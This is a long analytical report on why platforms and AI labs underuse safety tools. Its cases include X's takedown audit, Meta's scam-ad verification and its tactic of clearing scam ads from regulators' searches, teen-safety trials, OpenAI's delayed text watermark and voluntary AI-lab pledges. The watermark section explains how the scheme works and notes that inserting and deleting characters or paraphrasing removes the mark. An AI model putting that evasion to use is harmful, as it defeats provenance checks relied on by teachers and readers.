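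Incompetence is also a plausible explanation, because a large company runs many systems that separate teams built at different times. In trials before their main study, Qiwei and colleagues reported one of two identical pictures on X for copyright infringement. X left the other copy online, even when the same account had posted both. Finding an exact copy is one of the simplest jobs in moderation. Perhaps nobody had connected the complaints form to a matching system, or perhaps nobody thought it worth the effort.

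Incompetence alone should produce mistakes that reduce a company's income about as often as they protect it. But companies find some mistakes faster than others. An error that stops advertisers from paying will probably get attention the same day, while one that harms strangers can last for months. Incentives can therefore keep a fault in place even when nobody created it on purpose.

### Four tests for the role of incentives

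Some kinds of evidence are easier to explain by incentives than by anything else.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement worked, and the company reversed it | The company had no working tool | It made too many mistakes or invaded privacy |
| Enforcement improved quickly under outside pressure | A serious technical obstacle stood in the way | The company now removes too much |
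| The company treats similar content differently | It lacked the staff or skill to act | The two kinds of content differ in some relevant way |
| Internal records give cost as the reason | The motive was something else | The writer did not make the decision |

Meta's short-lived crackdown on Chinese advertisers meets the reversal test, but a reversal is weak evidence unless the reason for it is known. Apple also dropped a safety measure, though before launching it, and the reasons it gave were not about revenue.

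Grok produced fewer sexualised images after the January outcry, which meets the test of quick improvement and shows that xAI could have acted sooner. Whether a company should have acted sooner is a separate question, because pressure can also produce bad enforcement. Platforms also changed their rules under SESTA-FOSTA, and they removed a lot of lawful speech.

Internal records are the most direct evidence of a company's motive, and they can count for or against the company. One Meta employee wrote that punishing Chinese agencies would cost too much revenue. But when Meta's product managers decided not to automatically delete suspected child abuse material, their recorded reasons were false positives and a shortage of staff.

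A case that meets two tests is stronger than a case that meets one, but the advantage is smaller when the evidence for both tests comes from the same source. Meta's reversal in China and the remark about revenue both come from the documents that Reuters obtained. If those documents are unrepresentative, both pieces of evidence are weaker.

### Two ways to report the same picture

Outsiders can test whether a platform treats similar content differently without leaked documents, by creating the content themselves. Qiwei and colleagues used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

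The researchers reported the posts in the women's names, using X's copyright form for 25 and its nonconsensual nudity form for the other 25. On both forms, they wrote that the woman did not consent to the post and wanted X to remove it immediately.

| | Reported for copyright | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed | 25, all within 25 hours | None in 21 days |
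| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | Not applicable |
| Action against the accounts | All five temporarily suspended | None |

X's policy on nonconsensual nudity required it to suspend the original poster immediately and permanently. The five accounts that the researchers reported under that policy did not even receive a message.

The two routes have different legal force. The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove material promptly after a valid copyright notice, and a platform that ignores one can become liable for the infringement. When Qiwei and colleagues ran the study, no federal law required X to remove nonconsensual nudity, and Section 230 shielded it from liability. In the threshold formula, $L$ was therefore substantial for a copyright report and close to zero for a nonconsensual nudity report about the same pictures.

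X removed all 25 of the copyright-reported pictures and none of the other 25, but this result is less certain than it would be if X had made 50 separate decisions. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it probably handled each woman's reports together, which would leave about ten decisions. If the form made no difference and X acted on five of the ten, the chance that all five would be copyright cases is 1 in 252.

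The reports differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was longer, because X had answered a shorter one by asking for more information. The nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so X may have had trouble verifying those reports. The nudity reports were also harder to judge, since X allows consensual pornography and the posts carried ordinary pornographic hashtags. These differences might justify a delay or a request for proof, but they hardly justify three weeks without a response.

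The posts averaged only about eight views, so X might have given them low priority, but view counts were low in both groups. The study covers one platform at one time. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues note that a newer American law, the Take It Down Act, gave platforms until May 2026 to start removing such images within 48 hours of a report.

X's copyright process was fast but inaccurate. It accepted all 25 claims, even though they came from made-up people with randomly generated addresses. If a company treated every nudity report this way, anyone could easily get lawful pictures taken down.

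Copyright complaints also serve real victims poorly. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file a complaint about a picture she took herself but not about one a former partner took. X also gives her name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be someone she fears.

The audit shows that X had the staff and systems to remove a reported picture within a day, and it is good evidence that legal liability affected whether X acted. It doesn't show that X was protecting revenue, since removing a picture costs X the same income whichever form is used to report it. The researchers reported every post themselves, so the audit also did not test whether X was ignoring the output of a classifier.

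### Failures are easier to find than successes

Most of the evidence about unused tools comes from leaks, lawsuits and journalists, which are much more likely to reveal a failure than a success. An employee who thinks a safety team is doing well has little reason to leak its documents, and journalists rarely report on a tool that works despite its cost to the company.

Suppose companies have 100 safety tools and underuse 20 of them. If the public learns about half of the underused tools but only one in 40 of the others, it will hear of ten underused tools and two well-used ones. Someone who generalised from these known cases would conclude that companies underuse 83% of their safety tools, when the true share is 20%.

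This bias affects some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that a company can leave a working tool unused to save money, even if many good decisions go unreported. Comparisons within a company, such as Meta's Chinese advertising before and after the crackdown, are also fairly reliable. The bias does undermine estimates of how often companies behave this way. Those estimates could even be too low, because companies that put little in writing have fewer documents that can leak.

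Some companies have used their tools when no law required it. Google and Meta together made more than 32 million reports of child abuse material in 2023. The law required them to report what they found, but they searched for it voluntarily. Microsoft used StopNCII's hashes in Bing even though nothing compelled it to join. The four companies that promised to keep scanning European messages after April 2026 accepted some legal risk, although their statement doesn't prove how much they scanned.

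These are only partial counterexamples to the argument from incentives. Removing child abuse images costs almost no revenue, and a company that refused to look for them would damage its reputation. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much abuse the companies prevented, since many reports may concern copies of the same image. A company that kept a tool running at a large cost in revenue, with no legal duty to do so and little publicity, would be a much better counterexample. Outsiders are also least likely to hear about such cases.

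The bias would be smaller if every company regularly disclosed its results. Under the new European exemption, companies that scan private messages must publish yearly figures on what they found, how often their tools were wrong and how users' complaints ended. The first reports, due in early 2027, will cover successes as well as failures, but they will not cover companies that chose not to scan.

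## What has made companies use their tools

In the threshold formula, a company acts on weaker evidence when $L$, its own cost of leaving harm in place, rises. Regulators, courts and card networks have raised that cost, and some companies then adopted tools they had gone without for years. The evidence that the pressure caused the change varies. In one case the company's staff wrote down the calculation, but in others there is little evidence beyond the fact that the change came after the pressure.

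### Taiwan's fines for unverified advertisers

Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before selling it adverts. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, reports that Meta could introduce full verification in any country in under six weeks. Meta expected to spend about $2 billion verifying all advertisers and to lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels, by blocking those who stayed unverified. It decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it.

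Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, got it, and still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then verified its advertisers ahead of the deadline.

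Before the rule, Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from adverts that broke its own policies. 1,900 fines would have cancelled that out. Staff recorded this reasoning at the time, so the link between penalty and action is about as clear as outsiders could hope for. It also fits a plan that executives showed Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, to concentrate on countries where Meta feared it would soon be regulated. The Reuters stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce describe this plan.

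It is harder to say how much fraud the rule prevented. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam adverts fell by 96% and impersonation adverts by 94%. In Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification, including Taiwan and Singapore, the immediate drop in scam adverts was no more than 29%. The ministry had also built software to scan Meta's adverts and a website for reporting fraud, so its figures don't isolate the effect of verification.

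Some of the harm also went abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same adverts more often to people in other countries. According to one document, the revenue moved with the adverts and the harm would too. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be global to reduce scams rather than move them elsewhere.

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and says it has now verified more than 90% of them. No law required it to do this worldwide, so a large advertising company can evidently accept the cost without a threat as large as Taiwan's.

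### Britain's hash-matching code

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII, to find intimate images shared without consent. The code took effect on 30 September. These companies must either use hash matching or prove that another method works equally well, and Ofcom (2026) warned that it could fine those that do neither.

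By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk, concentrating on pornography and messaging. Several were connecting to StopNCII. Several others had blocked visitors from Britain, and Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. Ofcom hasn't named any of the services, so outsiders can't check which ones adopted the tool or whether it works.

The rule is still the most likely explanation for the new adopters, because StopNCII had been available since 2021 and these services adopted it within about five months of Ofcom's decision. But Ofcom is reporting on the success of its own programme, and "several" out of 25 could be a small minority.

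It is harder to explain why Google agreed in September 2025 to use the hashes. The American Take It Down Act had become law in May, Ofcom had begun consulting on the code in June, and a parliamentary committee had urged Google to join. Google mentioned survivors' wishes, not the law, and nobody can tell which pressure mattered most.

The connection is closer in the case of a single website. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. It announced the fine and the site's new age checks together. This is only one site, but its owner had evidently been able to add the checks.

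### The Take It Down Act and the ban on nudification apps

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The law covers AI-generated fakes as well as real pictures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law, and its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

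FTC (2026) lists Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest and Reddit among the companies that received such letters. The letters advise platforms to consider hashing the images they remove, so that nobody can post them again, and sharing the hashes with StopNCII, or with NCMEC if the person shown is a minor. This part is only advice. The legal duty begins when somebody reports an image, whereas Ofcom's code calls for checking uploads before any report. The legal duty also covers only "identical" copies, which leaves out cropped ones.

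The law still gives platforms a financial reason to act on reports. In the audit by Qiwei and colleagues, X ignored 25 nudity reports. If it ignored reports from 25 real victims today, and the FTC counted each case as a violation, the penalty could reach $1.3 million.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found some way to report fake intimate images on all but one, Apple's App Store. Roblox said its direct reporting tool would open on the day of the deadline, and Meta said it had complied for months. The deadline probably explains some of these forms, but a form is useful only if somebody acts on the reports. Repeating the X audit would be a good way to check whether anybody does.

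The law may help most when victims report images on their own, because people with professional help already did quite well. SWGfL, the charity that runs StopNCII, says in *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* that its British helpline reported 20,841 images in 2025, about a third more than the year before, and that 94% of the content came down.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). But the duty in those letters is only to remove images on request. The European Union has gone further by banning nudification apps themselves, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It added the ban to its AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, about seven months after the flood of Grok images.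 The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December, which is too recent for any evidence of its effects. Britain's Parliament has also decided to criminalize making or supplying nudification tools.

### The trials against Meta

American lawsuits over teenagers' safety produced their first large results in 2026. A Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A New Mexico court in Santa Fe held that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled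 with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, began in late October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

| Case | Outcome | Money | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
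| First Los Angeles trial | March verdict against Meta and YouTube | $6 million, half of it punitive | Meta appealed in July and YouTube planned to |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Meta settled with both teenagers in October | Not reported | Trial expected to continue against Snap alone |
| New Mexico | March verdict that Meta broke consumer law, August nuisance ruling | $375 million penalty and $567 million fund | Meta says it will appeal |
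| 52 attorneys general | Settlement in August | $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more on conditions | Needed a court's approval |

The New Mexico sums equal about two days of Meta's 2024 revenue, and the first $12 billion of the settlement comes to 0.7% of that revenue a year. The $6 million verdict matters mainly because it may predict the outcome of thousands of similar pending lawsuits. If 2,000 of them ended the same way, the companies would owe $12 billion. Meta says it will appeal the separate $25 billion privacy penalty in New Mexico.

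Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to make changes for teenagers in New Mexico. Meta may not recommend a teenager's account to an adult who has no connection to them. According to an internal document from 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Meta must have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, and must close all of an adult's accounts after one proven case. Teenagers may use Facebook and Instagram for at most 90 hours a month combined.

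These orders will last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Meta被新墨西哥州法院裁定支付5.67亿美元 称将提起上诉* (2026). Teenagers in New Mexico may therefore wait a long time for any protection that Meta doesn't already offer.

The national settlement overlaps with these orders. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day (ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). According to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*, Meta will also block them between midnight and 6 a.m. and must run an age-detection system that outside experts test every year. Parents can lift the time limits.

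The lawsuits clearly caused the changes that Meta accepted as terms of the settlement. Their influence on what Meta did earlier is less certain. Biedscheid found that Meta "made significant improvements to adolescent protections" while the New Mexico case was under way, and Meta introduced Teen Accounts nine months after the state sued. But legislators and parents were pressing Meta over the same months. The courts were slow, taking 32 months from New Mexico's complaint to the order.

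A court that can bind only one company also has to consider that company's competitors. In *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, Hendrix (2026) explains that New Mexico wanted Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay. Judge Biedscheid agreed that these features could feed compulsive use, but he refused to order their removal, partly because the order could damage Meta while its rivals kept the same features, and partly because of free-speech law and Section 230.

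The national settlement uses money to address the same problem. Meta will pay the additional $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and limits, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta may have been willing to pay more if its rivals faced the same rules, or the states may have proposed the clause to get the whole industry to change.

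### Card networks and advertisers

Payment companies got results much faster than the courts. On 4 December 2020 Nicholas Kristof wrote in The New York Times that Pornhub hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Visa and Mastercard said they were reviewing their business with the site, and on 8 December Pornhub stopped unverified users from uploading. Two days later both companies cut off card payments to the site. On 14 December Pornhub suspended every video from an unverified uploader, and the number of videos on the site fell from about 13.5 million to fewer than 5 million.

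The dates suggest that publicity and the threat of losing payments led Pornhub to adopt the rule on new uploads, and that the actual loss led it to carry out the mass removal. It is hard to think of another reason for a company to remove well over half its library in a day. Pornhub had been able to verify uploaders before, since it already had a programme for verified performers.

This measure was also very blunt. Pornhub did not check which of the millions of videos were abusive, and performers who sold lawful videos there lost their income from card payments. Verification confirms who uploaded a video but does not show whether everyone in it consented.

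Advertisers have a weaker record than the card networks. In February 2019 Disney and Nestlé paused their YouTube adverts after a video showed how paedophiles used the comments under videos of children. Within two weeks YouTube announced that it would disable comments on most videos featuring minors. But when more than 1,000 companies boycotted Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, its revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of advertisers, mostly small ones, so no group of famous brands could hurt it as the card networks had hurt Pornhub.

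### Scam adverts that regulators could not find

A company under pressure can also improve what its critics see without improving enforcement as much. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta did this in Japan, where it feared the government would make it verify all advertisers.

Meta runs a public, searchable Ad Library of the adverts on its platforms, and Japanese officials were searching it to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find fraudulent adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious adverts that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, the staff had gone four days without finding one. A Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification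 rule.

Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running and the officials' usual searches would find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the officials find none and may conclude the problem is solved, even though 97% of the scams are still running. A random sample of all adverts would prevent this, because Meta could improve the result only by removing scams everywhere.

Meta made the method part of a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. Under the playbook, about a year before Meta expects a verification law, it offers regulators a voluntary scheme and asks for time for the scheme to work. After six months, it verifies only "new and risky" advertisers. If the law comes anyway, staff should keep asking for an extension. In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist told colleagues that the final text contained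 no new commitments.

Stone said it was "disingenuous" to call these deletions misleading, because Meta removes the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He said that verification is "not a silver bullet", that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, and that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of Meta's revenue.

Stone is right that deleting a scam advert protects the people who would have seen it. Meta also began to rerun its checks on every advert that appeared in a new library search, which would catch some scams its filters had missed. But a team trying to protect the most users would have started with the adverts that reached the most people. Meta's staff instead chose keywords to match what regulators might search for, and described their task as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

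### What compulsion costs

Penalties can push a company into removing too much. Suppose a lawful picture is worth $1 to a platform, a wrongful removal costs it another $1, and the FTC penalises one in a hundred violations. The expected penalty for leaving up a nonconsensual image is then about $531. By the threshold formula, the platform saves money by removing any reported picture with more than a 0.4% chance of being nonconsensual.

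Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act creates this kind of incentive, to "shoot first, ask questions never". The law gives platforms immunity when they wrongly remove something in good faith, so they face little legal risk from such mistakes. She worries most about false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* (Branum, 2025) also warns of abusive requests, but points out that the law's vague requirements let a company do the bare minimum for victims. A platform could easily remove too much and still do too little for victims, by deleting whatever people report while making its reporting form hard to find.

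Pfefferkorn also expects political favour to affect enforcement. She thinks platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face few consequences, while others rush to look compliant. Although this is only a prediction, President Trump did tell Congress that "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", and the FTC decides which companies to pursue. If X expects no penalty, the law does not change its $L$.

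Fixed costs are hardest on small services. Meta earned $53,088 about every ten seconds in 2024, while a volunteer-run forum might not take in that much in a year. Some of the services that blocked British visitors may have decided that compliance would cost more than those visitors were worth. Blocking protects the company from British law, but a victim in Britain gains little if the rest of the world can still see her pictures. Ofcom plans to give smaller services practical help with hash matching, which would be better than losing those services.

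Court orders can also reduce privacy. Meta had already stopped offering end-to-end encryption on Instagram, and Biedscheid ordered it not to restore it for users in New Mexico during the five years. He exempted WhatsApp because he thought the benefits of its encryption outweighed the risks.

Biedscheid also found that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act hindered a tool for protecting children. The act restricts the collection of data from anyone under 13 without a parent's consent, and Meta needs such data to train a classifier that recognises users too young to be on Instagram. The judge concluded that he could not order stricter age checks for the youngest users, and left the problem to Congress and the regulators.

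## What AI labs promised voluntarily and did when it was costly

A voluntary measure is a safety practice that a company adopts without being legally required to, and can weaken or drop on its own. Much of what AI labs do about safety is voluntary. Their promises are easiest to judge when keeping them would mean losing users, revenue or time.

By about mid-2023, OpenAI had a working method for marking ChatGPT's text so that software could recognise it later. The company first offered its customers a text watermark in October 2026, two months after a European law began to require one.

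### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a chatbot's word choices that readers can't see but a detector with the right key can find. A chatbot writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate a probability, then normally uses a random number to choose among them. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might both be likely, and readers won't mind which one appears. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words.

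Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years, proposed a method of this kind in 2022. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives that word a probability of $p_i$, the program picks the word with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.8. The values are 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey", so the chatbot writes "grey". The numbers would be different after other words, and over many sentences the chatbot would still write "overcast" 60% of the time. The watermark therefore doesn't make the model more likely to choose odd words.

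To check a passage, the detector recalculates the number for each word. The numbers average about 0.5 in text written without the key, and higher in watermarked text because the program favoured words with high numbers. If every word in a watermarked text had been a choice between two equally likely options, the average would be 0.67.

Real text offers fewer choices. In a hypothetical text where one word in five is such a choice and the rest have no alternative, the average is only 0.53. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human passages would then catch about a quarter of watermarked 200-word passages and about 83% of 800-word ones. Code and factual writing are even harder to watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the next word.

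### Why OpenAI kept its watermark back

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's tool for detecting ChatGPT text in August 2024, using internal documents and unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

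In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of its own users the same month, 69% expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024) in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. These users made $R$ large in the threshold formula, while $L$ was small because the harm from unmarked essays and spam fell mostly on teachers and readers.

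OpenAI publicly gave other reasons for not releasing the watermark. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another AI model. A user could remove it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

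The first reason is correct but incomplete, because a watermark that fails against determined cheats can still catch people who paste an answer straight into an essay, and many probably do. Willison's version of the argument is better. With several good chatbots available, a cheat can switch to one without a watermark, so a company that acts alone loses customers and prevents little cheating.

The worry about non-native writers depends on how they use the chatbot. Anthropic points out that a watermark attaches only to words the model chooses, so someone who asks it to correct their grammar may get back text with no detectable watermark. But in a translation, the model chooses every word, so the detector couldn't distinguish an essay someone wrote in Spanish and had translated from one the chatbot wrote entirely. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026)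 argues more broadly that text watermarks burden legitimate users most.

The internal documents suggest that OpenAI was also thinking about its reputation. In June 2024 its staff decided to look at less controversial alternatives, and they wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. They thought OpenAI would risk its "credibility as responsible actors" without one. A year later, a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed the text watermark as an unreleased research project.

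### Google's watermark and the European law

Google put a text watermark into its chatbot, Gemini, before any law required it. Google DeepMind published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The researchers had used it on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in how often people gave watermarked and unwatermarked answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Google has since built SynthID into Gemini and released the text method to other developers, according to InfoQ (2026). The fear of losing users that stopped OpenAI therefore did not stop Google, although Google had less to lose because it earns most of its money from advertising rather than chatbot subscriptions.

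Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a way that machines can detect. The method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). Older models have a transition period.

In June, OpenAI backed the EU's code of practice for marking AI-generated content in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). On 5 October, it announced a text watermark "in response to the EU AI Act" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It planned to introduce the watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere can turn it on, but ChatGPT's text stays unmarked outside the EU. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

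OpenAI published test results for its new watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. The rates were much lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

The target for false positives was 1%. If a school checked 1,000 short essays, including 100 that pupils had copied unedited from ChatGPT, the detector would correctly flag about 80 of the copied essays and wrongly flag about nine of the honest ones. That is accurate enough for a teacher to start a conversation with a pupil, but not to punish one.

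These results make OpenAI's hesitation look more reasonable than the 99.9% figure did, though textGrain may differ from the method OpenAI had in 2023. The earlier watermark fits the definition of an unused tool in that it existed and OpenAI could have applied it. Whether it worked well enough depends on the use. It was probably good enough to estimate how much of a large collection of spam or propaganda came from ChatGPT, where a few errors matter little, but not to accuse individuals.

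Most of the weaknesses OpenAI cited in 2024 were still there in 2026, but it released a watermark anyway and made it the default only where the law applied, so the law evidently changed its decision. Other companies responded similarly. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that some of the thirteen companies it examined had publicly committed to watermarking only after the European law and a similar Californian one took effect.

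Anthropic also introduced its watermark to comply with the European law, but applied it to users worldwide because, it said, it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its customers outside Europe could switch to ChatGPT to avoid a watermark, much like the scenario in OpenAI's survey. Dozens of people posted that they had cancelled, but Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). That was two days after the company explained the change, so the evidence is early, and it comes from an interested party. If it holds up, the 30% figure greatly overstated how much business a company would lose by adding a watermark.

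OpenAI moved faster with images and audio than with text. It adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, and it lets the public check both, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, a teacher or an editor still has to rely on someone with access to the detector. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the European law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

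### Scores for the White House commitments

OpenAI did not break a formal promise by withholding its text watermark. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitment on watermarks covered only audio and visual content. OpenAI therefore received full marks on that commitment in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

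The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of them separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scores are informative, but some depend on close judgements about vague promises.

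| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| First seven companies to sign | 69% |
| Next eight | 45% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

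A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each requirement on weights with public information, so others could probably disclose more.

High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, many of them because they don't make models that produce sound or pictures. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and NCMEC. The researchers credited such steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. A company that runs a good classifier but acts only on near-certain warnings would earn the same point as one that acts on all its reliable warnings.

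The detailed results fit the idea that companies keep the promises that suit them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with the government in the way the companies had committed to. But publishing a list of capabilities is much easier to document than giving a team authority, so the method may have produced some of this gap.

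The scores don't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The researchers suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their business already worked the way they promised. A voluntary scheme also covers only the companies that join, and xAI, which limited Grok's image editing only after a public outcry, is not among the 16 that did.

### Child-safety pledges

Eleven AI companies have promised to keep their products from generating or spreading child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, collects their progress reports. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the year to April 2025.

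Companies could answer Thorn's survey, send a link to a report they had already published, or both. Thorn did not audit any of the information. It compared what a company had done with what it had promised only if the company agreed, so the companies that were compared probably had less to hide or less to do to keep their promises.

The first promise was to keep abuse images out of training data, because a model that learns from them can produce new ones. The companies' answers differed a good deal:

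| Company | What it reported about its training data |
|---|---|
| Google | Uses hash matching and classifiers, and found and reported abuse images in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Was still setting up hash matching, and had begun to filter explicit images |
| Meta | Filters its data, apart from data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from sources it considers safe |
| Mistral AI | Has checked all of its data, but would not disclose how well its classifiers perform |
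| Civitai and Invoke | Have no training data, because they don't develop their own models |

Thorn found no gap between promise and action at Civitai and Invoke, but they had no data that needed cleaning. Google's answer is the most persuasive because it reported finding abuse images in its own data. The company had evidently looked, and the finding was embarrassing to admit.

Anthropic had not finished implementing hash matching, a basic safeguard more than a decade old, by the time of the report. The delay was less serious than it would have been at some other labs, because Anthropic released no models that generate pictures, video or audio during that period. It also reported the gap itself, which a company that wanted only good publicity might not have done.

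Meta's exception for safe sources may be a weakness, because one of its criteria is whether a platform publicly says that it looks for and removes abuse images. Such a statement would not have revealed the 2023 lapse in Twitter's hash matching.

The companies risk little by publishing these reports. The reports contain few figures that outsiders could use to compare companies, and a poor answer brings bad publicity at worst. Thorn also supplies detection software to technology companies, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

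### Promises to pause, and exceptions for rivals

The most expensive promise an AI lab can make is to stop developing more powerful models. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other labs did not.

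Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping while competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to disclose more about risk and to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

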